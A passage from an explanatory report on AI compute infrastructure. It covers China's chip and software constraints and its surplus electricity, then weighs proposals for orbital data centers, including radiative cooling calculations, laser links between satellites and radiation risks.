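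Blablová and Rahman (2025) identify software as a second obstacle in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers describe Huawei's tools as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman also examined 130 notable language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. This may be changing. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend 950 in April 2026, and Chinese cloud companies then ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips.

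China will therefore probably build more sites with gigawatt power supplies before 2030, but they will rank much lower by compute than by power. This could change quickly if the US decides to sell advanced chips to China, or if Chinese memory production progresses faster than Epoch AI expects. China's surplus electricity would then become an advantage.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid grids and neighbours by putting chips on satellites, which can stay in sunlight almost all the time. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites carrying its TPUs by early 2027. It thought launch prices might fall enough by the mid-2030s to make larger systems competitive. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

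Cooling is a major engineering problem. Without air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it:

P = ε × σ × A × T<sup>4</sup>

Here ε is the surface's emissivity (at most 1), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins. A panel at 45°C with an emissivity of 0.9 that radiates from both sides sheds about 1,000 watts per square metre. A gigawatt of chips would need about one square kilometre of such panels and roughly three square kilometres of solar cells.

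The chips would also have to exchange data by laser between moving satellites. Google proposes flying the satellites no more than a few hundred metres apart, because the beams spread with distance. Radiation can corrupt data and damage chips, and technicians could not replace failed parts.
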